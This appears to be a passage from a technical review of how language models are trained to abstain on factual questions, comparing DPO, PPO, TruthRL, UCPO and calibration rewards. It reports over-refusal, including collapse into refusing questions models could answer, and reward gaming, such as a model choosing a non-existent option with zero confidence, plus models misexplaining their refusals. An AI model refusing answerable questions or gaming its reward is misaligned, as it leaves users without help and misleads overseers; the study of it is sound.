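Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant, often 0.1. The loss starts at ln 2, about 0.69. With *β* at 0.1, it falls to about 0.63 if the better reply becomes twice as likely and the worse one half as likely.

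### Three methods on the same questions

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* They sampled ten answers from Llama 2 7B Chat to each TriviaQA question and counted a question as known only if all ten were correct. The supervised target was one of the model's own correct answers for each known question, and a fixed statement that the question was beyond the model's knowledge for the rest.

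For DPO, they first used supervised learning to train a copy of the model on half of these examples, then had it answer the other half. On known questions, they paired a correct answer (better) with a refusal (worse). On unknown questions, they paired a refusal (better) with one of the model's wrong answers (worse). The question about the dwarf in *The Lord of the Rings*, which the model got right three times in ten, would count as unknown. Its pair would contain a refusal and the wrong answer "Thorin", but not the correct answer, "Gimli".

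They also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. They trained a reward model on the same kind of pairs, then trained the language model to write replies that the reward model scored highly.

The table gives percentages of all questions. A refusal counts as justified if the question was labelled unknown. None of the models was trained on Natural Questions. The last row is calculated from the labels.

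| Method | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: justified refusals | TriviaQA: total | Natural Questions: correct | Natural Questions: justified refusals | Natural Questions: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4 | 29.6 | 66.9 | 19.8 | 41.7 | 61.5 |
| Supervised | 28.6 | 46.2 | 74.8 | 15.9 | 54.0 | 69.9 |
| DPO | 39.3 | 38.6 | 77.9 | 20.9 | 45.6 | 66.5 |
| PPO | 35.9 | 40.6 | 76.5 | 23.1 | 42.1 | 65.2 |
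| Refusing everything | 0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 75.4 | 75.4 |

The supervised model refused 43% of the TriviaQA questions that the original model had always answered correctly. The DPO model gave many more correct answers and had a higher total. On Natural Questions the supervised model had the higher total, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to preference optimisation encouraging the model to answer. But a model that refused every question there would have had a higher total than any of the trained models, so the DPO model's lower total doesn't show that its ability to tell when to refuse generalised less well.

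It is also doubtful that DPO improved judgement on TriviaQA. When the supervised model answered a question labelled unknown, it was right about a third of the time. If the DPO model was right equally often on the unknown questions it answered, it refused about 70% of unknown questions and 24% of known ones. The supervised model refused 84% and 43%. Both pairs of figures give a sensitivity of about 1.2, as does the same estimate for PPO. On this rough calculation, DPO mostly made the model more willing to answer. The DPO model's higher total came largely from correct answers to partly known questions, where both a refusal and a correct answer count as a success.

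Every trained model refused a smaller share of unknown questions on the new dataset. The share fell from 84% to 72% for the supervised model, from 70% to 61% for DPO and from 74% to 56% for PPO, but stayed at about 55% with the prompt alone. On a third dataset, about artificial entities, the supervised and DPO models refused 98% of questions, but the refusal rate was already 92% with the prompt alone.

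DPO also needed some supervised training. When Cheng and colleagues left out a small supervised term they had added to the loss, the TriviaQA total dropped to 66.1%, slightly below the score from prompting alone. Part of that drop may be due to wording, because the model sometimes failed to write the refusal sentence properly, and the scoring program recognised refusals by looking for that sentence.

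### Pairs that leave partly known questions alone

In *Rejection Improves Reliability*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built preference pairs that treated partly known questions separately. If every sampled answer was correct, they ranked a correct answer above a refusal. If none was, they ranked a refusal above a wrong answer. If only some were correct, they ranked a correct answer above a wrong one and did not rank refusal. For questions without an answer key, they ranked answering above refusing if more than half the samples agreed, and refusing above answering otherwise. They trained a reward model on these pairs and then used it to train Llama 2 7B Chat with PPO.

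On TriviaQA, wrong answers fell from 38.8% to 18.1% of all questions, and correct answers fell from 58.9% to 50.1%. If the model's remaining answers stayed the same, it refused 53% of the questions it had previously answered wrongly and 15% of those it had answered correctly. These rates give a sensitivity of about 1.1, close to the estimates for Cheng and colleagues' models.

Xu and colleagues argue that their method transfers better than supervised training. After supervised training on arithmetic, the model refused about 80% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and solved 4.7%. Their model refused 43% and solved 17%. However, it had trained on GSM8K problems, without the answers, and the supervised model had not. Their model also did worse on GSM8K than a method with no refusal training, which sampled ten answers to each question and withheld an answer when the samples disagreed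 too much. That method gave more correct answers (20.1% of all problems against 17.0%) and far fewer wrong ones (22.9% against 40.4%), but used ten times as much computation per question.

One of their baselines was simpler, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. On arithmetic, it did barely better than prompting the model to be cautious. The following year, another group got much better results with the same reward.

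### The reward in TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used those three values to train models on CRAG, a collection of factual questions. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly. Its expected reward for answering is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

and its reward for refusing is 0. An ideal policy therefore answers whenever *p* is above one half. If a refusal earns *r* instead of 0, the model should answer when 2*p* − 1 is greater than *r*, which means when *p* is above (1 + *r*)/2. A developer who wants answers only at 75% confidence or more would set *r* to 0.5.

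The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several replies to each question and compares them:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group of eight contains one correct answer, five wrong ones and two refusals. The mean reward is −0.5, so the refusals, which have a reward of 0, are above average and become more likely. With five correct answers and one wrong one, the mean is 0.5 and the refusals become less likely. Refusals therefore become more likely whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones, which matches the ideal policy.

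The next table shows results averaged over CRAG and three datasets not used in training, all without supporting documents. The supervised baseline is a version of R-Tuning with refusals as targets.

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
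| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The two trained Llama models refused about equally often, so their risk can be compared. TruthRL was wrong in 40% of its answers and R-Tuning in 63%, no better than the untrained model's 62%. But R-Tuning, as Wei and colleagues applied it, was a weak form of supervised training. They labelled a question unknown only if none of 256 samples contained a correct answer, and they trained the model to give the reference answer to every other question, even if it had produced that answer only once in 256 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues found that training on barely known facts can damage recall, so R-Tuning's poor results may come more from worse answers than from badly chosen refusals. The other Zhang and colleagues also found that TruthRL chose its refusals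 no better than semantic entropy did at matched answer rates.

Wei and colleagues also tested DPO, this time with supporting documents. After one round, Llama was wrong on 51.1% of questions, compared with 18.8% for TruthRL. When they rebuilt the preference pairs from the model's latest answers before each round, errors fell to 31.7% after three rounds, then rose to 42.8% after a fourth. The early gains are consistent with the idea that fresh samples matter. However, for questions the model could sometimes answer, they paired correct answers with wrong ones and never with refusals, so this DPO model, unlike the one in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, was not trained against over-refusal.

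In another test, they added fixed labels to TruthRL's reward, so that refusing a question labelled unknown earned 1 instead of 0. The average score (correct minus wrong) fell slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that fixed labels can't keep up with changes in what the model knows during training.

On GSM8K, the TruthRL model refused 2.7% of problems and the R-Tuning model refused 91.3%. Ordinary supervised training on the same factual questions had cut the model's accuracy in mathematics from 83% to 16%. The R-Tuning model may therefore have refused so many problems partly because it could no longer solve them, so the gap is not clear evidence that reinforcement learning works better.

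### When the refusal reward doesn't set the refusal rate

In theory, raising the refusal reward from −0.5 to 0 and then to 0.5 raises the chance of being right that a model needs before it should answer from 25% to 50% and then to 75%. On CRAG with documents, Wei and colleagues' model refused 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions at these settings. Zhang and colleagues found an even smaller effect in most of their tests. Training could still have worked despite these small changes. If a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong on most questions, its chance of being right is between 25% and 75% on only a few, so even an ideal policy would hardly change.

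When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that marked answers with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model refused about 96% of questions and got almost none right. When a checker rejects correct answers because of their wording, refusing scores better than answering far more often than it should.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed value in between for a refusal. On mathematics, Qwen3-8B, which solved about three-quarters of the test problems before training, hardly ever refused. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved about a fifth before training, refused 100% of the time during training when a refusal earned 0.5 or more.

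They blame the way GRPO calculates advantages, because refusals fall below the group's average as the model improves. But under this reward, that happens only when the proportion of given answers that are correct exceeds the refusal reward, so favouring answers is right for each question taken alone. A likelier problem is that the questions share one set of weights, so thousands of updates that favour answering easy questions can also make the model answer hard ones. A model that refuses everything also stops producing the correct attempts it could learn from.

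UCPO, their repair, compares correct and wrong answers only with each other. It then gives each refusal a fraction *γ* of the advantage that a correct answer receives:

*γ* = [*W* ÷ (*U* + *W*)] × (1 − *U*) − [*R* ÷ (*R* + *W*)] × *U*

*R*, *W* and *U* are the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals in the group. With one correct answer, six wrong ones and one refusal, *γ* is about 0.73, so refusing becomes more likely. With three correct, one wrong and four refusals, it is about −0.28, so refusing becomes less likely. UCPO also discards any group without both a correct answer and a wrong one, so questions the model never gets right, which are the clearest cases for refusal, contribute nothing to training.

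UCPO prevented the total collapse. Llama refused 39% of the mathematics test problems and was right on 28% of those it answered, up from 19% before training. It is less clear that UCPO made Llama better at choosing what to refuse. We can calculate from the published scores that on MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama refused 26% of questions with UCPO and 17% with a fixed reward of 0.5. If its answers were otherwise as good as those of a model trained only for accuracy, the sensitivities are about 1.0 and 1.1 respectively. UCPO therefore made Llama refuse more questions than the fixed reward did, but no better at choosing which ones.

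### How a model can stop answering questions it knows

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* *and the KL Anchor*, explain mathematically why refusals can take over. They give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −*λ* for a wrong answer, so an ideal policy answers when *p* is above *λ*/(1 + *λ*). Let the model answer with probability *a* = σ(*v*), where *v* is a number that training adjusts. The push on *v* from one question is

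*a*(1 − *a*) × [(1 + *λ*)*p* − *λ* − *β*(*v* − *v*₀)]

The first part of the bracket is the expected reward for answering. The last term comes from the KL anchor, a penalty meant to keep the model close to its starting point, *v*₀. Both are multiplied by *a*(1 − *a*), so both have less effect as the model stops answering. The factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time.

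If each question had its own *v*, this would do little harm, since only questions below the threshold would drift towards refusal. But a language model uses the same weights for all questions. If answering everything would lose points on average, training on the hard questions lowers the model's tendency to answer any question, including the easy ones. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

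Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. The model had to start its response with one of two words, which committed it to answering or refusing. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps in all three runs. When forced to answer these questions, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, as a control, the median stayed at 1.000.

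In a single run, a 7-billion-weight model collapsed just as fast, answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, with a median of 1.0 but a mean of 0.65. It refused questions that it could nearly always answer, which is the clearest evidence that a rising refusal rate can be unrelated to what a model knows.

GRPO can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty for wrong answers, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If seven replies in a group of eight are refusals and one is a wrong answer, the wrong answer's advantage is −√7, or about −2.65, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. A correct answer in the same position gets +2.65. Once answers are this rare, the model learns to answer when its chance of being correct is above 50%, whatever threshold the developer intended. The same arithmetic applies if the developer changes the reward for refusing,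 which may partly explain why that reward sometimes has so little effect.

TruthRL did not collapse in this way. Che and colleagues point out that its penalty was already 1, so normalisation left the intended threshold unchanged, and that answering every question may not have lost points on its training data. The second explanation may not cover every case. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on 48% of CRAG's test questions and right on 31% before training, yet it still answered about a third of them afterwards. TruthRL's models also reasoned before deciding whether to answer, and nobody has tested whether the collapse occurs in models that do this.

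### Training on questions with no answer

*Abstain-R1* penalises over-refusal more heavily. Apart from a point for correct formatting, a question with an answer earns 1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a refusal. An unanswerable question earns 0.3 for a refusal, plus 0.7 if the model correctly explains what is missing or mistaken. A model that recognises a question as answerable therefore gets the most reward by always guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right. This trains the model to detect defective questions but discourages it from refusing answerable ones when it doesn't know the answer.

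Its experiments do allow a comparison with supervised training. Sensitivity here means how well refusals separate unanswerable questions from answerable ones, and is calculated from the published rates.

| Training | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First supervised stage only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 1.0 |
| Longer supervised training | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 1.5 |
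| Reinforcement learning, no penalty for over-refusal | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 1.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 1.3 |

The penalty greatly reduced over-refusal by shifting the model's threshold for refusing, but it did not change how well the model separated the two kinds of question. The longer supervised training separated them best, although it needed worked examples from a much larger model and left accuracy about ten points below that of the final version. In this test, reinforcement learning's advantage was that it preserved the model's answers.

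When the researchers left unanswerable questions out of training, the model refused only 4.4% of such questions at test time, while its accuracy on answerable questions rose to 67.5%. Most reinforcement learning for reasoning is closer to this version, because it rewards correct answers but not refusals. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect more widely, in tests of 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that were unanswerable, underspecified, out of date or based on false premises. Fine-tuning for reasoning worsened refusal by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which those models had trained on most.

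The models may have mainly lost the habit of refusing, rather than the information they need to do it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable, but that the models often don't refuse when it isn't. Both papers mainly study defective questions and models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weaker evidence about facts that a current model has forgotten.

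### Rewarding honest confidence

Another option, which Wu and colleagues also used, is to have the model always answer and state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the same reward, *y* − (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's true chance of being right is *p* and it says so honestly, its expected reward is

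*p* − *p*(1 − *p*)² − (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*²

This rises with *p*, so the model also gains by improving its answers.

The exact form of the penalty matters. With a logarithmic penalty, honest confidence still gets the highest expected reward for any given answer, but if the model's probability of being correct is *p*, that reward is *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.34 that is about −0.30. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0, which is the higher reward whenever *p* is below about 0.65. Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy prediction task in which the model could also name an option that didn't exist. With the logarithmic penalty, it named that option with zero confidence almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration and an accuracy of 0%. With the squared penalty, it reached 34.4% accuracy and an expected calibration error of 0.02. *The Hitchhiker's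 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the squared penalty can never exceed 1, so it can't outweigh the point for a correct answer.

Che and colleagues recommend a similar reward to fix collapse, because a model that always answers cannot drift towards refusing. They give correctness twice the weight, since under the formula above the incentive to improve almost disappears on questions the model nearly always gets wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B this way on the mixture that had caused the collapse and measured its confidence with a probe. The share of questions it would answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

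Wei and colleagues object that even a perfectly calibrated model will state falsehoods if it always answers. That is true of a model used alone, but not if a program withholds its low-confidence answers.

The evidence of transfer is also better for stated confidence than for refusal, because Wu and colleagues' training on mathematics improved stated confidence on factual trivia too. TruthRL's transfer from factual questions to mathematics is much harder to interpret, because the model refused only 2.7% of the mathematics problems. Its gains on new factual datasets are larger, but they combine better answers with better refusals. Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests that refusal alone may not transfer, because their model stopped refusing unanswerable questions once the prompt no longer told it to.

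## Does the model learn about itself, or about which questions are hard?

Refusal training can improve a model's choice of which questions to refuse, even on datasets it was not trained on, but it is still unclear what the model has learned. Hardly any model can correctly answer when a little-known academic was born, so refusing is usually right for every model. A model could learn to refuse such questions without using any information about its own memory, as the question-difficulty hypothesis supposes.

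Models' mistakes overlap a great deal. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, compared three open models of similar size and found that any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. Suppose models A and B overlap to that extent, and each gets 60 of 100 questions right:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 50 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 30 |

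If A refused every question that B gets wrong, 30 of its 40 refusals would prevent an error, and its risk would fall from 40% to 17%. Its sensitivity would be about 1.6, higher than most of the values calculated above for refusal-trained models. Yet A would have decided whether to answer or refuse each question using only B's results.

### Can a model predict its own errors better than an outsider can?

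One way to separate the two explanations is to train a model and an equally capable second model on the same labels, then have both predict which questions the first model answers correctly. If the first model has useful information about itself, its predictions should be more accurate.

Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2022 to check whether P(IK), a model's prediction that it knows an answer, measured only question difficulty. They used two models, A and B, with the same design and 12 billion weights each, but different pretraining data. They trained copies of both models to predict A's results on trivia questions, and other copies to predict B's. The table gives the AUROC of the predictions.

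| Model making the prediction | Predicting A's results | Predicting B's results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

B predicted its own results better than A did, but the two models predicted A's results equally well. Averaging the two comparisons cancels out any difference in how well the models predict in general, and leaves an advantage of 0.013 for a model predicting its own results.

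On the 650 questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 46% and model B's was 41%. On the 826 that only B got right, A's average was 41% and B's was 48%. So P(IK) contained a little information about the particular model.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) turned this comparison into a general test of introspection. They asked models about their own hypothetical behaviour, such as what the second character of their reply to a given prompt would be. After training on its own past behaviour, Llama 3.1 70B predicted such properties correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same facts about Llama, was correct 31.8% of the time, and more training examples barely improved its accuracy. GPT-4o likewise predicted its own behaviour more accurately (49.4%) than Llama did (36.6%).

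These gaps are much larger than the one Kadavath and colleagues found, but the task is different. A model can in principle work out what it would say and then report the second character, whereas whether its answer is true also depends on the world. The imaginary model that always gives the same wrong years for Santa Anna's vice-presidency could predict its own answer perfectly and still fail to predict that it was wrong. Models also did not always have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama itself at predicting whether Llama would change its answer under questioning (76.5% against 74.5%).

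Later studies also disagree about whether a model has special insight into its own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that an outside model predicted a target model's behaviour better than the target did itself, when both had the same record of the target's past behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour were more useful for predicting it than explanations written by other models. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model might predict itself better than another model does just because the two differ in training data or built-in tendencies, without any introspection.

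### The same test on factual knowledge

On factual questions, a model has little or no advantage over other models in predicting its own results. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own and each other's results on MMLU. Qwen predicted Llama's results better than Llama did. The strength of the predictor mattered more than whether the results were its own.

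Ashuach and colleagues suspected that a model's own internal states predict its correctness better than another model's states do, but that agreement between models was hiding this advantage. If two models get mostly the same questions right, signs that one will succeed also predict the other's success. They trained probes to predict a model's correctness from either its own states or another model's states on the same question. Across all questions, the model's own states usually gave little or no advantage. When the same probes were tested only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the model's own states gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as expected if it reflects the recall of particular facts. The model's own states gave no such advantage in mathematics.

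The signal is real but very weak. By our calculation from the published differences, probes on a model's own states had an AUROC of roughly 0.53 to 0.59 on disputed TriviaQA questions, even at the best layer, compared with roughly 0.48 to 0.55 for the best outside model. Outside models have a handicap on these questions, because any sign that they know the answer now leads to the wrong prediction. But that handicap could exist only if models' internal states contained information about what each particular model knows.

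These probes learned from all the questions, so training did little to make them pick up what was specific to one model. Refusal training has the same weakness. When most of the questions a model fails are hard for every model, learning which questions are generally hard reduces the training loss almost as much as self-knowledge would.

### Following a stated threshold

Even good self-knowledge improves refusals only if the model acts on it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a test's scoring rule in the prompt, with a threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns *t* and a wrong answer earns 0. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* on average, so it should answer only when *p* exceeds *t*. With *t* at 0.75, this is equivalent to scoring a correct answer 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −3.

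Kalai and colleagues tried the rule on four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models refused more often as the threshold *t* rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than they would have by refusing every question.

Moon tested the rule on 12 versions of four smaller open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights. Their refusals rose from 20% to 91% after one line told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", while raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect. Without that line, the higher threshold lowered refusals by 5.5 percentage points. On 40% of the questions, one version of OLMo 3 refused at one threshold but answered at a stricter one.

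The models refused many questions that they had a better than even chance of answering correctly. At a threshold of 0.5 with the extra line, they answered only about 7% of the questions. Moon also rescaled P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, to match actual accuracy. The rescaled probability was above 50% for 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right.

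Lack of self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, Moon put the probability that a proposed answer was correct directly into the prompt, so the model only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models responded much more to the stated probability, but the threshold still had little effect on how often they refused ordinary questions.

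### Training on another model's labels

Moon then trained OLMo 3 7B to follow the rule, using 2,276 TriviaQA questions. The model had to answer if the original model's rescaled P(True) exceeded the threshold in the prompt, and say "I don't know" otherwise. Training used thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and the model did not learn to apply other thresholds consistently. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more, and 1% at 0.75.

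To find out what the refusals were based on, Moon compared the trained model's choice of questions with three alternatives that answered the same number:

| Alternative | Information it used | How the trained model compared |
|---|---|---|
| Surface rule | the dataset, the type of fact and the subject's popularity | better, by 0.027 points per question |
| Difficulty for other models | how often other models got each question right | no better |
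| Swapped labels | OLMo trained in the same way, but on labels made for Qwen2.5-7B | no better (a difference of −0.001) |

The trained model had learned more than a few surface cues. But labels made for it worked no better than labels made for a different model, so Moon describes what it learned as a "difficulty prior", a general expectation about which questions are hard. Qwen2.5-7B, given the same training, did better with its own labels than with OLMo's, by 0.020 points per question, though this result comes from a single training run and 500 questions. Moon had decided in advance to claim self-knowledge only if both models did better with their own labels.

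This is the most direct test so far of whether refusal training depends on a model's own knowledge, but a tie between the two sets of labels has more than one explanation. If OLMo already has an internal signal of its own uncertainty, it could learn to match Qwen's labels by using that signal, because Qwen's labels agree with OLMo's on most questions. It would then refuse based on its own uncertainty, even though the labels described another model. Swapping the labels shows whether the training data need to be specific to the model. Binder and colleagues instead swapped the model that makes the prediction, which is better evidence of where the prediction comes from.

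The comparison with other models' accuracy avoids this problem because it uses nothing from inside OLMo. It also sets a high standard, since it uses those models' actual results on the test questions, which a deployed model would not have. So "difficulty prior" fairly describes what the experiment showed, but OLMo may still have used its own uncertainty to some extent.

The refusals also depended heavily on the prompt. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the share of questions the trained model answered at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 1% to 93–94%. The request changed neither the difficulty of the questions nor what the model knew, so knowledge of either cannot explain the rise. The same request raised the original model's share from 38% to 97%. Training had therefore made the model refuse much more under the usual wording, but only slightly more when asked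 to be brief. A version trained on four thresholds instead of two responded more sensibly to the threshold, but still answered 93% of questions after the request for brevity. Wang and colleagues' model similarly stopped refusing when they removed the instruction to refuse.

### Refusing because the option is there

Models can also abstain when a question has a definite answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, asked three commercial models whether the conclusions of logic problems were true or false. Every problem had a definite answer. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.

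When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, such as "Cerulean" or "Triangular", the models chose it almost as often. One model's explanation described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. When the researchers removed the extra option and asked the same questions again, the models answered about 66% correctly. But when the models were asked why they had chosen "Unknown", their explanations attributed the choice to the problem at least 94.6% of the time, describing it as impossible for anyone to answer.

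The problems the models marked "Unknown" were harder for them than average. Without the extra option, they would have answered about two-thirds of these correctly, compared with about 79% of all the problems. Random guessing would get half. The models seem to have used a rough sense of difficulty to decide when to refuse, but with far too high a threshold for answering.

Adding "Unknown" made little difference on four-option exam questions, including tests of science and medical knowledge. The true-or-false problems, where it had an effect, supplied all the necessary facts, so they tested reasoning rather than recall. Even so, researchers who measure refusals by adding an option may partly be measuring the effect of the option.

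### Training a model to say whether it knows

The best case for self-knowledge comes from Park, Meyerson and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026). They asked each model a factual question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. Their main score is sensitivity, calculated from how often the model says "yes" when its answer is right and when it is wrong.

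Their training method makes many copies of a model and adds random noise to each copy's weights. Each copy earns a point for every correct answer and another point whenever its "yes" or "no" matches the result. The method then moves the original weights towards those of the copies that scored best. Both points are necessary because when Park and colleagues rewarded only the match, the model started replying "I don't know" to every factual question, which made "no" the right reply every time. They had to slow the training down to prevent this.

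They trained the models only on English questions from TriviaQA. The table gives sensitivity before and after training for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Test | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.20 → 0.93 | 0.29 → 1.02 |
| FreebaseQA | 0.30 → 1.12 | 0.27 → 1.17 |
| Natural Questions | 0.19 → 0.79 | 0.34 → 0.84 |
| WebQuestions | 0.39 → 0.66 | 0.19 → 0.60 |
| Questions in Chinese | 0.08 → 0.29 | 0.50 → 0.56 |
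| Questions in Korean | 0.27 → 0.42 | 0.26 → 0.38 |
| Questions in Spanish | 0.49 → 0.63 | 0.44 → 0.72 |
| Newly learned fictional facts | 0.20 → 0.65 | not reported |

The improvement also extended to actual refusals. Park and colleagues told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know an answer, an instruction not included in the training. They measured the share of questions on which the model's factual answer, its "yes" or "no" and its decision to answer or refuse were all consistent. For the 3-billion-weight model, this share rose from 29% to 60%, though part of the rise may be due to the model giving more correct answers.

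This is broader transfer than most refusal training has achieved. It counts strongly against the lower-bar hypothesis but is weaker evidence against the question-difficulty hypothesis. Sensitivity removes the effect of a general preference for "yes" or "no", but a model that says "yes" to easy questions and "no" to hard ones will still score well. Sensitivity after training was highest on FreebaseQA, where cues about obscure subjects could easily carry over because its trivia is much like TriviaQA's. The controls that Park and colleagues describe deal with response bias, wording, topic and language, but don't compare a model's own results with another model's.

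The results in other languages are also less useful than they look. After training, the smaller model answered only 6% of the Chinese questions correctly, but the published scores imply that it said it knew the answer to about 97% of them, up from about 93% before training. Its ranking of the questions had improved slightly, but its replies were almost useless for deciding when to refuse.

The test on fictional facts could in principle rule out the explanation that the model learns only a general sense of which questions are hard. Park and colleagues trained the smaller model on half of a set of questions about invented events, and it then answered 51% correctly. No outside model could predict from the questions alone which of these facts it had learned. They then gave the model the usual training on TriviaQA and asked it whether it knew the answers to the fictional questions. Sensitivity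 rose from 0.20 to 0.65, and they conclude that the model was using its own knowledge.

However, their other published figures make this result look fragile. The model's "yes" or "no" matched its actual performance on 48.97% of the questions. A model with the same accuracy that said "no" every time would have matched on 48.91%. Combined with a sensitivity of 0.65, this means the model said "yes" to only about one question in a thousand. Those few were more likely to be ones it could answer, but the score depends on a handful of replies. A measure based on the probability of "yes", which Park and colleagues used for TriviaQA, would be much better evidence.

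They also tested R-Tuning on a small Qwen model, where it lowered sensitivity from 0.44 to −0.24. This may be weak evidence about the refusals that R-Tuning teaches, because the test required a "yes" or "no" before the answer, while R-Tuning trains a model to comment after answering. The model's accuracy also fell from 43% to 21%.

### When is a sense of difficulty enough?

For many uses, it may not matter whether a good refusal comes from a model's knowledge of itself or from its sense of which questions are hard. In the example with models A and B, refusing whatever B got wrong prevented three-quarters of A's errors, though A also lost one-sixth of its correct answers. If training can teach mostly general difficulty, developers could also save effort by reusing one model's labels for another. Moon's result with OLMo suggests that this would sometimes work about as well as making new labels.

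Relying on general difficulty works less well the more a model's knowledge differs from that of other models. If a company fine-tunes a model on its own repair manuals, the model might refuse questions about part numbers that it was trained to answer, because they look obscure. A small model that learned to refuse from a larger model's labels has the opposite problem. It lacks many facts that the larger model recalls easily, so it would answer questions about them and often get them wrong.

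Judging a question's difficulty also does not help a model detect its confident errors about well-known subjects, such as the associated errors in Cheang and colleagues' experiment, which could not be detected from a person's popularity. Users may be especially likely to trust these mistakes because the questions seem like ones a model should be able to answer.

The right threshold can change even if the ranking is still useful. Moon rescaled P(True) using results from TriviaQA and then applied it to PopQA, which contains many questions about little-known subjects. With a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if it had refused them all. When Moon rescaled it on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the system was too cautious instead. A developer would therefore need some graded answers to the kind of questions users ask. The most informative would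 be questions on which the model and a comparable one disagree, because judging by a question's difficulty and judging by the model's own knowledge lead to different decisions on those questions.
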